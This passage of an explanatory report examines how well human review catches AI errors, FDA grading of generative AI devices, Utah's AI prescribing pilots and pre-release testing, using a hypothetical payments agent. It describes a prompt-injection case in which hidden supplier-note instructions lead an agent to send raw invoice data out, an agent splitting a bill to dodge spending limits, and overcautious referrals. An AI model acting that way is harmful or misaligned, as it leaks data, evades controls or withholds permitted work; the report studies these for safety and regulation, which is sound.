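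The ranked list did surprisingly badly, given the FDA's earlier preference for lists over single answers. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists with the list overrode its top diagnosis only 20% of the time, compared with about 70% in the other two AI groups. The groups aren't fully comparable, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats. When the analysis included only cases where the formats were all correct or all wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. Still, the result is another reason not to treat a list of options as a safeguard in itself.

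Links to sources are closer to what the fourth criterion asks for. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested them with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and could change their own. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the outcome depended heavily on the citations:

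- If no citation seemed to support the AI's answer, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%).
- If at least one did, they kept it in 8 of 23 (34.8%).

The numbers are small, and physicians who already found the answer persuasive may have been quicker to see support for it in the citation. But the physicians read the sources, which is roughly what the FDA hopes they will do, and a source that seemed relevant led most of them to abandon a correct answer.

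### When clinicians do better with AI

On average, the same physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Chanda and colleagues counted 110 answers that changed from wrong to right and 23 that changed from right to wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three other randomised trials. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In another, it improved their decisions about patient care, but they took longer. In the third, from 2026, doctors did better with AI whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

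*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports some reassuring evidence from a trial with real patients, which tested for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely do better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have noticed a serious error.

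The good and bad results are compatible, because much depends on how often the software is wrong. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, the standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. By a rough calculation, if clinicians received advice from a mixture of the two, the gains and losses would cancel out when about 20% of the advice came from the biased model (2.9 ÷ 14.2). Below that share, clinicians would be more accurate on average, even though they would be no better at spotting bad advice. Current models make fewer mistakes than those in most of these experiments, so the average gain may well be larger now. But a regulator who counts on review as a safeguard needs to know how many of the remaining mistakes the reviewer catches, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

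*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimate before seeing the AI's. They then abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Time pressure did not change that rate, but it made the resulting errors larger.

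The value of training is harder to assess. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from AI when they have been trained in it, but the doctors in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of such training and still followed bad advice.

### Loss of skill

Review could also weaken if people lose the ability to do the work themselves. The main medical evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). Four Polish centres introduced software that points out possible growths during the examination. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without the software, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the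 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the doctors had lost skill. The before-and-after comparison wasn't randomised, and the two groups of patients differed in sex ratio and in the use of sedation. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different study, takes the opposite view and calls that study's results reassuring.

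Detection generally improves when the software is on. A meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. So the possible loss of skill matters mainly when the software is unavailable or wrong, which is when a reviewer is supposed to help. A clerk who has spent a year approving an agent's invoice matches may likewise be worse at matching invoices by hand.

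### How people approve what agents do

Most data on agents come from programming, where people adopted them first. A coding agent typically asks permission before it changes a file or runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work.

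Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic swapped one ordinary request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session, but about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, and the testers had no project of their own to lose, but the catch rate is very low even with a generous allowance for both.

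Experienced users more often let AI agents act without approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This is a sensible way to supervise code, which people can usually restore from an earlier version, but an interruption may come too late to stop a payment.

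Users' accounts of their own behavior fit these figures. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful approval defeats the purpose, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". The paper also describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Most of the actions that went beyond the agent's remit had a person's explicit approval.

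*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, approval was automatic. In 31, the approval request gave too little information, for example by showing a command without its effect on the files.

People review a request more carefully when it is rare or plainly important. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants almost always examined the agent's action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. This suggests that agents should ask for confirmation less often, and only for things that matter.

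But effort alone doesn't guarantee a good check. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they missed the defects as on tasks where they caught them.

Better screens can help reviewers. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 agent actions each, half of them unsafe, in email, documents and procurement. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file and ask for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the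 request looks fine unless the reviewer knows where the file came from.

| What the reviewer sees | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
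| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from organising it, between the last two rows, could be chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions, and they were expecting trouble, unlike a clerk doing routine work.

### Seven seconds per payment

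The hypothetical company's clerk has about a minute for each drafted payment if the work is spread over the whole day. But clerks have other work, and an approval queue is easy to leave until the end of the day. If the clerk approves the day's roughly 500 drafts in the last hour, each payment gets 7.2 seconds (3,600 seconds ÷ 500).

A clerk who reviews 500 payments in an hour has 7.2 seconds for each, which is perhaps enough to compare two totals but not to open the delivery record. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the barest screen took a median of more than twice as long and approved 55% of the unsafe actions. With the best screen, the median was 33.2 seconds. At that pace, the clerk would review about 108 payments in an hour and need more than four and a half hours for all 500.

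The company could instead have ordinary program code release the payments where the amounts agree and the bank details have not changed. If that left 50 payments for the clerk, each would get 72 seconds. This is probably a better use of the clerk's hour, but the company should admit that nobody reviews the other 450. A regulator would have to treat those as payments the system makes on its own, and judge the matching rules on that basis.

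### What a regulator could require

A regulator could ask for evidence that human review works before counting it as a safeguard. The evidence would come first from the developer's trials with typical users and then from the customer's own records.

Time per decision is the easiest thing to measure, because the approval software can log it. A regulator should look at the distribution, since the average can be one minute even if 400 approvals came in a single burst. A minimum time would rule out the 7.2-second case, but it can't establish that anyone was paying attention. A developer could meet the minimum by adding a countdown to the approval button, and the clerk could read something else until it ended.

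The company would test the clerk's attention directly by slipping false drafts into the queue, such as a duplicate invoice or a changed bank account, and counting how many the clerk stops. The software must block these drafts from reaching the bank, much as Anthropic changed only the text that its testers saw. Some should contain errors that the agent doesn't flag, because the mammography readers did worst with those. The company should also count how many good payments the clerk refuses, because otherwise a clerk could pass the test by refusing everything.

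The number of planted errors also affects how accurately the company can measure a clerk's catch rate. A clerk who catches 18 out of 20 scores 90%, but at the usual 95% confidence level the true rate could be as low as about 70%. If the clerk catches 180 out of 200, the true rate is unlikely to be below 85%. By planting 50 errors a month, in 0.5% of the invoices, the company would reach 200 in four months.

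The score a reviewer needs depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose the agent gets 100 of its 10,000 monthly payments wrong. A clerk who caught errors at the rate of Anthropic's testers would let 86 of them through, while one who matched the best group in the approval experiment would let 24 through. Missing 24 errors may be tolerable if each costs $50, but not if each sends $50,000 to a fraudster.

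The override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers reject or change, is easy to measure but hard to interpret. A low rate can mean that the software is good or that reviewers aren't checking its proposals. The rate is more useful once the company knows how often the agent is wrong, for example from checking a sample of payments afterwards. If 2% of drafts are wrong and the clerk overrides only 0.2%, the clerk is catching at most a tenth of the errors. A high rate doesn't prove that review works, because the clerk may be rejecting correct drafts.

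The reviewer also has to be competent. Job titles and training certificates are weak evidence of competence, given how the trained doctors in Pakistan and the very experienced radiologists performed. A more direct test is to have clerks process some invoices every few months without seeing the agent's proposals. If their results get worse, the company learns that their skills are fading before it needs to rely on them. The test also gives clerks regular practice, which may slow the decline.

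Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to refuse, which is difficult to test from outside. A clerk may have the formal right to hold any payment but also a target of 500 a day and a manager who asks about every delay. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours left to deliver, "I'm not going to read anything." A regulator could ask for the record of held payments, what happened to each, and whether holding them counted against the clerk's targets. If a company has processed 100,000 payments and can't show one refusal that stood, its clerks probably don't have that authority in practice.

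## Grading software by how independently it acts

An app that tells a patient how much insulin to take and a pump that delivers the insulin both fail the four-part test, so both are medical devices. The test doesn't show which needs stricter regulation. Agencies use scales to decide that, and the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper outlines a new one for generative AI.

### The FDA's two axes

The scale is a grid. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the horizontal axis shows how independently a software function acts. The vertical axis shows the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes four grades of activity, which also fit the hypothetical payments agent:

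| Grade of activity | Medical example | Payments agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-directive information | A risk score for future heart disease | Reports that 20 parts are missing from a delivery |
| Action-directing information | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care | Recommends paying $5,000 of a $5,200 bill |
| Action under a clinician's supervision | Prescribing a drug while a clinician oversees the software | Sends the $5,000 once a clerk approves |
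| Fully autonomous action | Prescribing the drug with no clinician involved | Sends the $5,000 itself |

Two software functions graded as equally independent can carry very different risks. The FDA compares software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed case of strep throat with software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. An unnecessary course of antibiotics usually causes no more than mild side effects, though a few people are allergic. Clot-dissolving drugs can save a patient whose stroke is caused by a blocked artery, but they can kill one whose stroke is caused by bleeding. The FDA therefore ranks the stroke software as higher risk, even if clinicians supervise both equally closely.

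Software that only gives information can also rank high. Innolitics reports that the FDA puts advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or on how to change an insulin dose, near the top of the grid, and advice on using hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy near the bottom.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As software becomes more autonomous, fewer people check its output, so an error is more likely to do harm. This reasoning depends on the checkers catching errors. If they did no better than Anthropic's testers, the third and fourth grades would be almost equally risky.

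The FDA is also considering whether to move a function up the consequences axis when its users can't easily judge the output. That could apply to software for patients, to measurements and laboratory tests, and possibly to specialist tools that generalists use. The concern is reasonable, but the consequences axis is an odd place for it. If a patient can't spot a wrong dose, the error is more likely to reach them, but it is no more harmful when it does.

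A program that decides when a patient needs urgent care can delay treatment by reacting too little or send healthy people to hospital by reacting too much. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists unnecessary care, anxiety and a gradual loss of trust as effects of overreacting. A developer therefore can't make such a program safe just by having it refer everyone to a doctor.

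Covington notes that the FDA's proposal doesn't specify which generative AI functions are devices, how the grid relates to Classes I to III, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require. The grid would therefore add to the yes-or-no test without replacing it, and developers can't yet use it to work out what they need to do.

### How conversations and disclaimers affect the grade

The FDA treats the difference between informing and directing as a matter of degree. Hall Render explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or focused on action, even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend".

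Chatbots are hard to grade because a single conversation can cover much of that range. Suppose a patient with diabetes asks what a normal morning glucose reading is, and the chatbot answers. The patient then types in the day's reading, and the chatbot replies that it is high. Next, the patient asks whether 22 units of insulin tonight would be too much. If the chatbot answers, it is helping to set a dose, although each message followed naturally from the one before.

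The FDA is considering whether to assess such products over realistic conversations, according to Crowell & Moring. A regulator could then grade a product by the most directive response that ordinary users get from it. Tests by Weissman and colleagues showed that telling the model to stay general wouldn't be enough. But a general-purpose assistant will discuss nearly anything, so this rule would give it a high grade on nearly every subject. To get a lower grade, a developer would have to restrict what the product can discuss.

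Adding "talk to your doctor" to software's advice doesn't necessarily lower its grade. If a chatbot tells a patient to take 22 units of insulin and adds that line, the patient still has a specific dose and no better way of checking it, and can take the insulin before any doctor replies. Withholding the dose until a clinician responds would be different, because the patient would have no instruction to follow until then. Likewise, when grading an agent that proposes payments, a regulator should ignore a line such as "please verify before paying" under the proposed payment.

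### The international matrix and Europe's Rule 11

In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national agencies that includes the FDA, published a matrix that sorts medical software into four risk categories, from I (lowest) to IV. The category depends on the seriousness of the patient's condition and the importance of the software's information, which may inform a clinician's decisions, drive them, or serve directly to diagnose or treat.

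The European Union has its own classification in Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in Class IIa by default. It moves to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. EU guidance, which the authorities revised in June 2025, relates this rule to the international matrix:

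| Patient's condition | Informs decisions | Drives decisions | Diagnoses or treats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | II (EU: IIa) | III (EU: IIb) | IV (EU: III) |
| Serious | I (EU: IIa) | II (EU: IIa) | III (EU: IIb) |
| Not serious | I (EU: IIa) | I (EU: IIa) | II (EU: IIa) |

Six of the nine combinations end up in Class IIa. A notified body has to check a Class IIa product before sale, whereas makers of most Class I products certify their own. Rule 11 classifies software by how much harm a decision could do, without distinguishing software that informs the decision from software that drives it, so a cautious notified body might choose a higher class than the table suggests. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would move some software to a lower class.

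Neither scale separates software that acts under supervision from software that acts alone. The top grade in the matrix, "diagnoses or treats", describes how people use the information. The FDA's grid adds the distinction between supervised and independent action, which a regulator of AI agents needs most. The EU has a separate rule, Rule 22, for one kind of device that acts. It puts treatment devices, such as automatic defibrillators, in Class III if they make their own diagnosis and largely determine the patient's care from it.

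### An eye test without an eye doctor

LumineticsCore was the first medical AI that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis on its own. The agency granted the De Novo request in April 2018, when the product was called IDx-DR. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and no specialist has to look at the images. The software reports either that it has found more than mild disease, so the patient should see an eye specialist, or that it hasn't, so the patient should repeat the test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

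The trial that supported the decision had usable results from 819 patients. The software caught 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Missing about one case in eight is easier to accept because the disease usually develops slowly and the next annual test may find it. A false alarm sends the patient to a specialist. The FDA also limited the original product to one model of camera and to adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

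The FDA's discussion paper counts assigning a diagnosis as taking action, even though the software changes only a record. This is useful for grading agents, because changing a record can have automatic effects. If a company's banking program pays every invoice marked "valid", an agent that can only mark invoices is making the payments, though it may look like advisory software.

### Automatic insulin dosing

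Closed-loop insulin systems act on the patient's body. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program calculates how much insulin the patient needs, and a pump delivers it. The FDA approved the first commercial system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in September 2016. It is called a "hybrid" because it adjusts background insulin by itself, but the user must still enter the carbohydrates in each meal. Nobody could approve each adjustment, since there can be hundreds in a day.

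The benefits are well established. In a six-month trial of a later system, Control-IQ, Brown and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to the closed loop or to a pump they controlled themselves. The closed-loop group's time within the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group stayed at 59%. The difference was about 2.6 hours a day.

In December 2019 the FDA created a Class II category for such dosing programs, based on Control-IQ, with specific requirements for testing and for safe communication between sensor, program and pump. Later products can use the 510(k) route. The EU still names closed-loop systems in Rule 22 as an example of Class III. The two authorities therefore grade much the same automation differently. American practice suggests that an agency can relax its treatment of software that acts on its own once it knows which controls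 the software needs.

These systems hand control back to the user when they can't work safely. If the 670G loses its sensor signal, or has delivered insulin at its maximum or minimum allowed rate for too long, it alerts the user and eventually leaves automatic mode. But when Lal and colleagues (2019) followed people who had started using the 670G, about a third stopped using automatic mode within a year, mostly because of problems with the sensor. An agent that hands back control too often may likewise lead users to switch off the safeguards or go back to doing the work by hand.

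### What the FDA cleared when it cleared UpDoc

UpDoc calls itself agentic. When UpDoc (2026) announced the clearance in June, its chief executive, Sharif Vakili, predicted that clinicians would be able to deploy agents "to help complete tasks autonomously on their behalf". In the company's example, the platform detects that a patient's glucose is too high, starts an insulin dose change within physician-approved limits, triggers a follow-up test and records everything in the patient's file.

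The product described in the FDA's clearance documents (2025, number K253281) is narrower. Besides glucose readings, patients report their meals, their symptoms and the doses they actually took. The software applies the clinician's rule to this information, and the app gives the next dose or tells the patient to eat something sweet, contact the clinician or seek medical attention. The documents don't mention ordering tests. The dosing is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose, and the FDA approved a plan for later changes to the product on the condition that the dosing stays deterministic.

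The dose can change by no more than 20% at a time unless the clinician sets another figure. It can rise only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, but it can fall daily. Raising the dose slowly and lowering it quickly makes sense because too much insulin can cause a dangerous fall in glucose within hours. Repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

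The 20% limit wouldn't be enough on its own, because four 20% increases in a row could more than double the dose (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07) in as little as 12 days. The clinician's maximum dose keeps the increases from continuing indefinitely.

Fixed rules also can't correct wrong inputs. If a patient reports a reading of 120 and the software records 220, the algorithm will apply its rule correctly to the wrong number. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) therefore argues that the main danger in such a design is the model passing on wrong facts rather than inventing a dose. The public documents give no error rate for that step.

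Like its predicate, d-Nav, UpDoc is in the FDA's product category for drug-dose calculators. That category comes under a regulation titled "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", which the agency wrote for software that estimates lung function. The company did no clinical testing for the application, but its founders had previously run a small randomised trial at Stanford of a voice assistant that adjusted insulin. Patients who used it reached a suitable dose much faster than those receiving ordinary care. The trial ended in December 2022, before the company launched, so it is evidence for the general approach and not for the cleared product.

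The reasoning behind the clearance is defensible if the conversation is only another way to enter data. It is less convincing if patients come to rely on the agent's explanations, or leave out a symptom because the agent didn't ask about it. Comparing the agent with a keypad-operated dose calculator can't show whether patients do either.

UpDoc's design may also explain why the US health department says the FDA hasn't yet authorised a generative AI device, even though the company says UpDoc uses language models. After UpDoc's announcement, MedTech Dive also reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. According to Katten, the FDA defines a generative AI device as one in which the technology is "integral" to its output or functionality. UpDoc's patients can enter everything by hand and receive the same dose, so the agency may not consider the language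 model integral, even if the cleared product contains one. No public FDA document confirms this explanation, and one could argue that conversation is integral to UpDoc because it is the product's main novelty.

The dispute shows a weakness in grading a product by its technology. UpDoc seems to use a language model and to be agentic, but neither description shows who sets the dose. On the FDA's grid, UpDoc's dosing function gives action-directing information with potentially serious consequences, and so would a version with no AI.

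### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets software go further and issue prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the licensing authorities can agree to relax a particular state rule for one company, initially for up to a year. The company must accept limits on what its product does and file regular reports.

The first prescribing pilot began with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. A physician must check its first renewals before they go to a pharmacy. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic could at first move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. The state later changed this to 250 for each group of drugs, and the office still has to approve each move. The stricter rule is better, because 250 correct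 renewals of blood-pressure tablets are little evidence that the software will handle antidepressants correctly.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case, and 97% of the recommended renewals were approved by at least one physician. Counting either physician's approval is generous, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

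In the other 28% of cases, the software referred the patient to a physician, and the reviewers thought 31% of these referrals were overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. Doing so would reduce delays for some patients but might let through renewals that a physician should have stopped, so a regulator should treat such tuning as a change to a safety setting.

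Nolla Health's pilot, which Utah approved in October 2026, goes a step beyond renewals. The software assesses patients with mild acne and chooses a first treatment from a short list of creams and gels. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review:

- **Patients 1 to 100:** a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
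- **Patients 101 to 500:** a physician reviews every prescription afterwards.
- **After patient 500:** a physician checks a weekly sample.

On the FDA's grid, Nolla's software moves from supervised to autonomous action after patient 100, though the software may not have changed. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With none in 500 patients, it could be as high as 0.6%. Such modest assurance is probably acceptable for acne cream, but it would be far too weak for the stroke drugs in the FDA's example.

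The state's policy follows similar reasoning. The state is less willing to test uses where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, and it has excluded emergencies and controlled drugs from every prescribing pilot so far. The software must stop and pass the case to a person if it finds a safety concern or a mismatch in the patient's records, and the patient can ask for a person at any time. The office also writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by handing over fewer cases. This is a good rule for any agent because developers usually have a commercial reason to automate more.

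Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises a commentary in which the law professor Michelle Mello credits Utah's Doctronic pilot with meaningful safeguards. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the pilot a flawed regulatory playbook. In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately and complained that it had learned of it only after the system was live. The state kept the pilot going and set up a joint working group with the board.

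The FDA's role is unclear. Utah says its agreements affect only state law and leave federal authority over devices intact. But according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, the FDA has called the Doctronic pilot outside its purview. This is hard to reconcile with the agency's own discussion paper, which gives prescribing a drug as an example of an action by a medical device. An agent can evidently take a higher-graded action than UpDoc and still face less federal review.

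### What permitted software has in common

Each of these products does one narrow job. LumineticsCore checks for one disease, the insulin products adjust one drug, and Nolla treats one mild skin condition. A narrow job lets a regulator list most of the ways the software could fail. Doctronic has the broadest job, covering about 190 drugs, but it can only continue treatment that a clinician has already chosen.

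They also have hard limits, such as a maximum dose, a fixed list of drugs or a set of permitted results. These limits work best when ordinary program code enforces them, because then neither a persuasive user nor a mistaken model can override them. UpDoc's dosing rules are the clearest example.

Finally, each has a defined point at which a person takes over. Most of the triggers are observable and testable, such as a lost sensor signal, an unreadable photograph or a symptom that isn't in the plan. This is safer than relying on the software to detect cases it can't handle. But someone must also be available to take over. When a pump leaves automatic mode at three in the morning, it sounds an alarm because the patient may be asleep.

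These features don't prove that the products are safe. Regulators chose to permit software with these features, so there is little experience of comparable software without them. The evidence of benefit is strong for closed-loop insulin, moderate for LumineticsCore and still limited for UpDoc and the Utah pilots.

### The payments agent at two spending limits

Suppose the company lets its agent pay invoices on its own up to a fixed amount, if the supplier is established and its bank details haven't changed. Everything else goes to the clerk. The company considers limits of $500 and $50,000 per payment.

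The agent is fully autonomous below either limit, so its position on the activity axis is the same, but the consequences of an error differ. With the lower limit, a wrong payment is a nuisance, and the company can often recover the money from a supplier it knows. With the higher limit, a single error could leave a small company unable to pay its staff. The agent would pay the $5,200 invoice with the missing parts under the higher limit, but would send it to the clerk under the lower one.

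If the agent gets 100 payments a month wrong, the company could lose at most $50,000 with the lower limit and $5 million with the higher one. Actual losses would be smaller, since most invoices are below the limit. But a limit on each payment isn't enough. At about 500 payments a day, an agent with a $500 limit could still send out $250,000 in a day before anyone noticed a fault. It could also pay the $5,200 bill in 11 parts, each within the limit. The company therefore also needs a daily limit and a limit per supplier, much as UpDoc's clinicians set a maximum dose in addition to the limit on each change. The banking software should enforce all three.

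The limit also changes the clerk's work. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 monthly invoices are for less than $500 and qualify for automatic payment. The clerk then has about 95 a day to review, or 38 seconds each if the work takes an hour. With a $50,000 limit, perhaps five a day would remain, and the clerk could spend 12 minutes on each. The clerk could then review the largest invoices much more carefully, but about 1,900 medium-sized ones a month would be paid without review.

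A regulator or a cautious company could start with a $500 limit and raise it in stages, as Utah does with Nolla. But success with small invoices would be weak evidence that the agent can handle large ones, which more often involve part-deliveries and disputed terms and attract more determined fraud. The clerk would therefore need to check a set number of payments in each price range before the company let the agent make payments in that range on its own, just as Doctronic must now complete 250 reviewed prescriptions for each group of drugs.

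## Testing an acting system before release

Raising a spending limit in stages reduces the harm a bad agent can do, but a regulator still needs some evidence before the agent makes its first payment. For most medical software, the evidence is largely a comparison with an older product, which works poorly when the new product does something the old one didn't.

### The limits of comparison with an older product

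A 510(k) clearance is only as reliable as the evidence behind the predicate. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, a body that advised the US government on health, concluded that the process was never designed to establish whether a device is safe and effective. The committee recommended replacing it, but the FDA kept it. In 2010 the company DePuy had recalled a metal hip implant, which reached the US market through 510(k) without a clinical trial, because unusually many patients needed a second operation.

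Small differences can also add up over a chain of predicates. Suppose payment software needed clearance. The first product flags invoices that don't match their purchase orders, the second suggests the correct amount, the third drafts the payment, and the fourth sends it unless the clerk objects. Each resembles the one before, and all four "help a company pay its suppliers correctly", but nobody has tested the fourth as a system that moves money. A strict reviewer would refuse to clear the fourth based on its similarity to the third, because sending money raises a new kind of safety question, and would require something like a De Novo request.

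Broad products cause a different problem. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* argues that the device framework works best for narrow tools from a single manufacturer. One company may now build a model, a second adapt it, and a third add plug-ins, with nobody clearly accountable for the result. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association complains that 510(k) limits how many medical uses a maker can seek approval for at once, which may slow adoption and raise costs.

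### Testing the finished product

Testers of ordinary software can run a representative sample of inputs and check the outputs. In a discussion paper quoted by RAPS, the FDA warns that the range of inputs and outputs for generative AI "may be too large for such testing to be practical". The agency therefore borrows from how medicine assesses doctors. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) points out that nobody tests a medical student on every case that might come up in a career. Schools and hospitals test a range of abilities and then watch the student work.

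The FDA calls its version a competency-based approach. Before sale, it requires benchmarking, which means standardised tests outside patient care, and clinical confirmation under realistic conditions. The law firm Covington reads the paper as keeping the existing legal standard of evidence for generative AI and changing only how developers meet it.

Under this approach, the maker would test the product that users get, not the foundation model alone. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that prompts, document retrieval, guardrails, workflow and screen design can all change how a device performs. The payments agent, for example, can't redirect a payment by changing a supplier's bank account number if it can only read the supplier list. If a customer also lets it edit the list, the same model can do much more damage with the same benchmark scores.

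Testing before release is harder to apply to general agents than to medical devices because customers often choose the agents' tools and permissions themselves. A regulator could approve only the configurations the developer has tested, and make customers who use other configurations responsible for testing them.

### The ten benchmark elements

Innolitics lists the ten elements that the FDA proposes, from which a maker would choose according to the product's use and risk. Most have an obvious equivalent for payments:

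| Element | What testers look for in a medical device | A test for the payments agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising danger | Timely escalation, without sending everyone to hospital | Holds a large payment after a sudden change of bank details |
| Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation, without refusing legitimate requests | Ignores instructions hidden in an invoice |
| Handling uncertainty | No false confidence about disputed or outdated facts | Reports that a scanned amount is unreadable |
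| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients | Applies the contract's payment terms |
| Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, no premature conclusion | Finds the delivery record before accepting the bill |
| Working with numbers | Correct doses and units, detection of implausible values | Notices a misplaced decimal point or wrong currency |
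| Communication | Clear language, no coercion, attention to automation bias | Tells the clerk plainly why it held a payment |
| Consistency | Similar results across repeated runs, rewording and long conversations | Makes the same decision if the documents arrive in another order |
| Performance across groups | Accuracy for different populations, accents and literacy levels | Handles small and foreign suppliers as well as large local ones |
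| Agentic competence | Safe plans, detection of tool errors, human checkpoints | See below |

Under several elements, excessive caution also counts as a failure. The tenth element applies only to agents. Its first part, in Innolitics' summary, is planning "inside the safety envelope". This means the whole plan must respect the limits, not just each step. An agent that split a large bill into small permitted payments would fail. The developer could test this by giving the agent a goal that is easiest to reach by breaking a rule. For example, a supplier threatens to stop deliveries unless it gets $5,200 today, and the only person who can approve the payment is away. The agent should report the problem and wait.

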